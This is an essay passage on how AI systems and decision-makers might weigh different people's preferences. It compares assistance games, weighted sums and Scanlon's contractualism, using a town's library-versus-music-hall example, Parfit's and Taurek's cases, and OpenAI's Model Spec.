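### Systems that keep asking

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should remain uncertain about what people want and keep learning from human behavior. He and his colleagues model this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but the machine doesn't know what they are. The machine starts with probabilities for different utility functions and updates them as the person acts or answers questions.

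Suppose a machine serves only Ben. It assigns a 60% probability to his preferring the hall to the library by 4 units and a 40% probability to his preferring the library by 4. Opening the hall at once is better than opening the library by 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 units on average. Asking Ben first and then doing what he wants is better than opening the library by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 units on average. Asking is therefore better than opening the hall at once unless the delay makes Ben worse off by more than 1.6 units. For similar reasons, Russell thinks that a machine uncertain about people's preferences will let them switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it is wrong about what they want.

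Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues extend the model to several people in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). The people first act for themselves, which shows the machine what they want, and the machine then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. They may be tempted to mislead it, but that means doing things they don't really want to do. If people get a large enough share of their total payoff from their own actions, each of them does best by acting honestly. For example, if Ana would gain 10 units by misleading the machine but lose 12 by acting out the pretence, she has no reason to try. This addresses the incentive to mislead but doesn't show how to weight people's preferences, because the payoffs the machine adds up are already on a common scale in the model.

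Uncertainty about weights behaves differently from uncertainty about one person's tastes. Suppose the machine serves both Ana and Ben and thinks that the ratio of Ben's weight to Ana's is either 1 or 5. By the rules of probability, new answers change the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(answers if the ratio is 5) / P(answers if the ratio is 1)

Ana and Ben each choose between lotteries according to their own utilities, so their answers are equally likely whichever ratio is correct. The fraction is therefore 1, and no number of questions will change the odds. But the choice of building depends on the ratio. If the designers treated uncertainty about the ratio like uncertainty about Ben's tastes, the machine might keep asking questions that could never help it decide.

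Evidence can sometimes help estimate part of the weight wᵢ = mᵢcᵢ. If the designers assume that quicker answers indicate stronger preferences, response times are evidence about the conversion, cᵢ, but collecting more of them can't show that the assumption is true. Ana's and Ben's choices also can't reveal the importance, mᵢ, unless we decide that people's opinions about who matters should count, and then those opinions need weights too. When a decision depends on something the machine can't learn, the machine should report the break-even ratio and let someone else decide.

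Inferring even one person's preferences from their behaviour requires assumptions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behaviour can come from a rational person with one set of goals or a thoroughly irrational person with the opposite goals, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably pick the right one. Armstrong's *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019) therefore proposes to build a person's utility function as well as discover it. It begins with partial preferences, the small comparisons people make in their heads, such as thinking how embarrassing it would be to arrive late. It weights each one, partly by how strongly the person holds it, and combines them. Armstrong aims for a good enough result and doesn't assume there is a single correct one.

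The weighting problem therefore arises even within one person. Ben may love concerts but wish he were more of a reader, and somebody has to decide how much the wish counts against the love. Armstrong relies on what Ben thinks about his own preferences, including which he would like to have more influence. This is a reasonable way to settle a conflict within Ben, but it doesn't settle one between Ben and Ana, because neither has the authority to say how much the other counts.

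### Who should set the weights

Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that stating weights and floors gives power to whoever sets them, and they leave open who that should be. Developers already have this power when they decide whom to hire as annotators. Stating the weights at least lets other people see the choice and object to it.

Different people could set different parts of the weights. Researchers are well placed to estimate the conversion, c, if they state the assumptions they use to compare people and show how the decision changes under other assumptions. They have no special authority over the importance, m, or the floors, so somebody accountable to the people affected should set those. A town has a council for this, but a chatbot with users in a hundred countries has no similar body. A company could gather a representative panel, but the company would still be choosing its members.

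Letting Ana and Ben vote on the weights won't help if they already know the options. Ana will support any ratio below 2.5 and Ben any ratio above it, so they will in effect be voting on the building. It would be better to agree on a ratio before anyone knows which decisions it will affect, just as the chances in a random draw have to be fixed before people report their preferences. But a vote on the weights also has to weight the voters. Someone who thinks Ben should count for more because he is poor may, for the same reason, object to giving each person one vote.

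## Agreement in place of a weighted sum

Every way of setting the weights has relied on a comparison or a scale that somebody could dispute, so perhaps looking for them is a mistake. If a decision ruins Ana's life and gives a million strangers a moment's pleasure each, nobody experiences the total. Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores "the separateness of persons" when it adds up gains and losses across people. On this view, the town should look for a principle it could justify to Ana and to Ben separately, instead of a ratio for weighting their preferences.

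### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed this idea into contractualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, his view is that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. To test a principle, we compare each person's objection to it with other people's objections to the alternatives. If a principle burdens Ben, but every alternative would burden somebody else more, Ben can't reasonably reject it. People may object only on their own behalf, so a group can't add up many small objections to outweigh one person's large one.

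People can also object to how a principle treats them. A rule that assigns a burden by race may leave people no worse off than drawing lots would, but those who bear the burden can object to the disrespect.

Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, somewhat regrets the name "contractualism", because his theory rests on people's reasons and not on any actual or hypothetical deal. He contrasts it with the view of Gerald Gaus, who thinks a rule is justified only if each citizen has reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no rule. This lets one person who thinks the needy undeserving block a duty to help them, and Scanlon asks what has become of respect for the needy. On his own view, no one can block a principle just by being stubborn.

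With only two residents, the town still has to find a ratio under contractualism. If objections are as strong as the preferences behind them, Ben's objection to the library is stronger than Ana's objection to the music hall only when the ratio is above the usual break-even value of 2.5.

The two approaches can give different answers when more people are involved. Suppose the ratio is 1 and there are three residents like Ben. The sum favours the hall, since together they gain 12 units and Ana loses 10. But none of the three has as strong an objection as Ana, so a contractualist would open the library. Copying a software mind would not help its owner under contractualism either, because a copy's objection is no stronger than the original's.

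### One large loss against many small ones

*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes Scanlon's own example of an accident at a television station. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station must turn off its transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if he waits.

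Suppose that waiting costs Jones 1,000 units, that the interruption costs each viewer 0.01, and that these units are comparable.

| Viewers | Their total loss from a rescue | Equal-weight sum | One-by-one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | Rescue | Rescue |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | Tie | Rescue |
| 100 million | 1,000,000 | Wait | Rescue |

Giving Jones extra weight only raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh him. If he counts a thousand times as much as a viewer, any audience above 100 million still outweighs him. Comparing his loss with each viewer's, one by one, also requires much less information. That comparison favours rescue even if we have overestimated Jones's loss ten-thousandfold, because his loss would still be 0.1, against 0.01 for each viewer. With 10,000 viewers, the sum no longer favours rescue if we have overestimated his loss by more than a factor of ten.

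Small losses can still add up within one life, which is one reason Scanlon assesses principles instead of single acts. If accidents interrupted every match, each viewer would have a stronger objection to a principle of immediate rescue. But if a viewer loses 0.01 units per interruption, that viewer would have to sit through 100,000 interruptions to match what Jones suffers.

Many people agree with Scanlon that the station should rescue Jones. Bertram, writing during the 2006 World Cup, doubted that as many people shared this view as Scanlon needed.

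### Cases where numbers seem to matter

Other cases make the ban on adding look much worse. In one from the philosopher John Taurek, a lifeguard can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them. Five swimmers are on one rock and one is on the other. All six have the same objection to being left to drown, so the principle hardest to reject may be to toss a coin, which gives everyone an even chance. Tossing a coin saves three people on average, although the lifeguard could save five.

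Some contractualists reply that the claim of one swimmer on the first rock cancels the claim of one on the second, leaving four people on the first rock whose claims nothing opposes. Tossing the coin anyway would treat those four as if they weren't there. But this argument works only when the individual claims are equal. Parfit imagines a choice between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people each suffering it for one day less. The one person has the strongest claim, so there is no tie, and contractualists seem to have to spare that person and let the million suffer.

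Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, calls the ban the "Individualist Restriction" and argues that contractualists should drop it. In a later example, he compares two ways of extending the lives of a woman called Blue and a million other people.

| Policy | Blue lives to | Each of the others lives to |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 30 |
| A | 70 | 30 |
| B | 35 | 35 |

Blue objects to B because she would lose 35 years of life. Nobody else loses more than five years under A, so the restriction selects A, although B would add about five million years of life in total. Parfit thinks A is clearly the wrong choice.

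Parfit accepts that we should sometimes help one person instead of many. If Blue faces 100 days of pain and each of the others faces 10, most people would spare Blue, even if the others' days add up to more. He explains this by saying that Blue has a stronger claim because she would be so much worse off than anyone else. But this is a form of weighting, since it makes the importance, m, in the formula wᵢ = mᵢcᵢ depend on how badly off a person is.

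Other philosophers would add up people's claims only when each claim is large enough compared with the one it opposes. Five years of life might count against 35, while fifteen minutes of football would not count against an hour of electric shocks. This view fits most of the cases, but somebody has to decide how large a claim must be, relative to the opposing one, to count.

### Fair principles for machines

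Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies a similar idea to AI. People disagree about which moral theory is true, and building one theory into a powerful machine would impose it on everyone else. He therefore thinks the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. Learning from human behaviour doesn't avoid the problem, since somebody has to choose whose behaviour the machine learns from.

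Gabriel also warns that how a machine is built may favour some principles over others. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, which suits utilitarianism much better than it suits rights, since rights protect individuals against the claims of the majority. In 2020 he thought contractualism would be especially hard to build in, because a machine would have to understand what a reason is. That is less of an obstacle now that developers can write principles in ordinary language and train models on them.

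*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues against making aggregate preferences the goal of AI. Its practical argument is about the data developers collect.

1. In training, people answer narrow questions, such as whether a response is harmful. Their answers may not reflect their own welfare or their overall moral views.
2. Adding up these answers equally can therefore do harm, for example when most annotators fail to notice an antisemitic trope.
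3. Designers should use whichever rule best serves the standard they care about.
4. So they should often depart from equal weights. They might give copyright holders a veto over copying, or choose annotators from the groups most at risk.

This is a convincing argument against choosing weights carelessly, but someone who wanted to maximise total satisfaction could accept every step, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge.

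Their political argument is about a single powerful AI that would try to satisfy everybody's preferences.

1. Any developer able to build it depends on investors and is subject to national laws, so none has an incentive to make it impartial.
2. Building it would concentrate immense power, and its creators' values would probably prevail.
3. Self-interested parties can all benefit from norms that limit the harm their systems do to one another.
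4. So negotiated norms are a more realistic goal.

A town council choosing a use for one building doesn't face the dangers described in the first two steps. The first step also counts against the conclusion, because developers with no incentive to be impartial may have little incentive to offer weaker parties fair terms.

The foundational argument is closer to the town's problem.

1. A weighted sum requires each person to be able to rank all the options, and requires their utilities to be comparable with other people's.
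2. People can't always rank their own options, and comparing one person with another needs a moral justification that utility theory doesn't supply.
3. People who will never agree on one scale for all consequences can still agree on particular norms.
4. So AI systems should follow standards that their designers can justify to everyone affected.

The second step shows that a weighted sum will often fail to rank options, but not that it is useless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept that one person's severe illness outweighs another's inconvenience in wearing a mask. The third step is more persuasive, because drivers with very different ideas of a good life can agree to stop at red lights.

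In this proposal, the norms depend on a system's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what its user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, and refuses to harm other people. By this standard, an assistant advising the town would explain that the choice depends on whether the ratio is above 2.5, then leave the decision to the council. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may emphasise holistic care and doctors accurate diagnosis. Pooling their preferences could hide this difference, although both professions accept principles such as patient autonomy. Li also warns that asking communities to define the norms could deepen inequality, because some are much better equipped to take part.

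If people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following the norms they would have agreed to, or letting each party run its own system where this does little harm to others. Neither suggestion helps Ana and Ben much. The town would need a theory of how they would bargain to work out what they would have agreed to, and they can't easily run separate systems because they have only one building.

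### Ordered duties in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, shows what a system governed by rules instead of a computed sum might look like. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a ranking of instructions by authority. Firm limits that neither developers nor users can override come first, followed by defaults that people can change. A model should refuse to help a user build a bomb, but it may insult a user who asks for a roast, because the request outranks the default against abuse. OpenAI adds that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, which it does not want its models to pursue autonomously.

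In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces them as a guide for situations that instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found the firmest limits unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same. But he points out that the five values often conflict, so the document is still about trade-offs.

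An order of authority settles a conflict only when the instructions are at different levels. For side effects, OpenAI lists considerations such as avoiding irreversible actions and wants its models to balance them against finishing the task quickly, but it gives no numerical weights. The order can also change. Mowshowitz notes that the rule on side effects moved down to a level that users can override.

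The Model Spec is also a better example of ordered duties than of agreement. OpenAI invites public feedback, but it writes the document and sets the limits itself. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company says its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

### Bargains and conflicting norms

Defenders of the weighted sum reply that agreement only moves the comparisons to the bargain's starting point, which is what each party gets if talks fail. If Ana and Ben bargain by Nash's method, the library's chance depends on whether the building would otherwise become an archive or an office. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the starting point must be fair, but to say whether the archive or the office is fair, the town has to judge how much Ana and Ben are each entitled to.

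Scanlon's theory needs a measure of how strong an objection is, even though it doesn't involve bargaining. That measure can be rough when one loss is enormous and the others are tiny, but it has to be as precise as the weights in a weighted sum when the losses are close.

Norms also conflict. Suppose the town promised Ben a music hall, but Ana would benefit more from a library. Scanlon thinks the town should ask which exceptions to promise-keeping people could reasonably reject, rather than weigh its duty to keep promises against its duty to help Ana. Ben can reject an exception that lets the town break a promise whenever somebody else would gain more, because then nobody could rely on its promises. A person in desperate need could object to a rule that allowed no exceptions, but Ana isn't in desperate need, so the town should open the hall.

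Contractualism is most useful in cases like this, where the town can reach an answer without knowing the ratio. Harder cases still require weighing. If the building were the only possible site for a clinic, the council would have to judge how serious a medical need justifies breaking the promise. Scanlon agrees that no general formula settles this and that some such questions may have no definite answer.

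### The weights implied by a system's choices

Harsanyi's theorem provides a more technical reply. A system that meets the theorem's conditions, including the VNM axioms and the Pareto condition, behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum, whatever its designers intended. To avoid this conclusion, a contractualist must deny at least one of the conditions.

Suppose that one of 100 million people, chosen at random, will end up in Jones's position, trapped in the transmitter room. Each person's expected loss from this risk is 1,000/100,000,000 = 0.00001 units, far less than the 0.01 they lose from an interruption. Before the draw, everybody therefore prefers a policy of waiting until the match ends, and by the Pareto condition that policy is better. But whoever the victim turns out to be, rescue is better on the one-by-one comparison. By the VNM axiom of independence, a policy that is better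 however the draw comes out is better overall, so the rescue policy should be better. The contractualist therefore can't accept the verdict about Jones, the Pareto condition and independence together.

Which one to give up depends on when we assess people's objections. Steuwer describes two main views in the debate about contractualism and risk. On the ex post view, we look at how things turn out. Somebody will suffer for an hour, so the station should adopt the rescue policy, although everybody would have preferred the policy of waiting. This gives up the Pareto condition for lotteries. On the ex ante view, we look at each person's prospects before the draw, and nobody objects to waiting. If the station then rescues Jones once it knows who he is, we give up independence, and the station abandons the policy that everyone preferred. If it waits, we give up the verdict that made contractualism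 attractive.

Comparing objections in pairs can also produce circular rankings, which violate the VNM axioms. Suppose three people get 2, 1 and 0 units from policy A, 0, 2 and 1 from policy B, and 1, 0 and 2 from policy C. The first person loses 2 units if we choose B over A, while nobody loses more than 1 if we choose A over B, so A is better. By the same reasoning, B is better than C, and C is better than A. We could instead compare all three policies together, judging each by the most that anyone falls short of their best result. The policies then tie, since each leaves one person 2 units short. But A is better than B when C isn't available, so the ranking of A and B depends on whether C is an option.

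A firm limit that no benefit can outweigh conflicts with another axiom. If a system would accept at most a one-in-a-million risk of crossing the limit to avoid one interrupted broadcast, it gives the limit a very high but finite weight, equal to about a million interruptions. If it would accept no risk at all, it can hardly act. Designers can avoid this choice by applying the limit to what a system knowingly does rather than to everything that might result, but they then need another rule for risks.

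Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject an earlier condition of the theorem, that a rational agent must be able to rank every pair of options. They argue that designers can build systems whose preferences are consistent only within a particular task, so no single ratio has to fit everything such a system does. If the system opens the library for Ana, an observer who trusts the utilities in the table can still infer that it treated the ratio as no higher than 2.5, at least for that decision.

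A contractualist can accept this inference and deny that the ratio was the reason for the choice. An observer might conclude that the town gave Ben at least 2.5 times Ana's weight, but the town kept its promise to him because he could have rejected a principle that let it break its word. The ratio is still worth calculating, because if agreed principles repeatedly treat one resident's strong preferences as worth a hundredth of another's, the first resident has good grounds for objecting to those principles.
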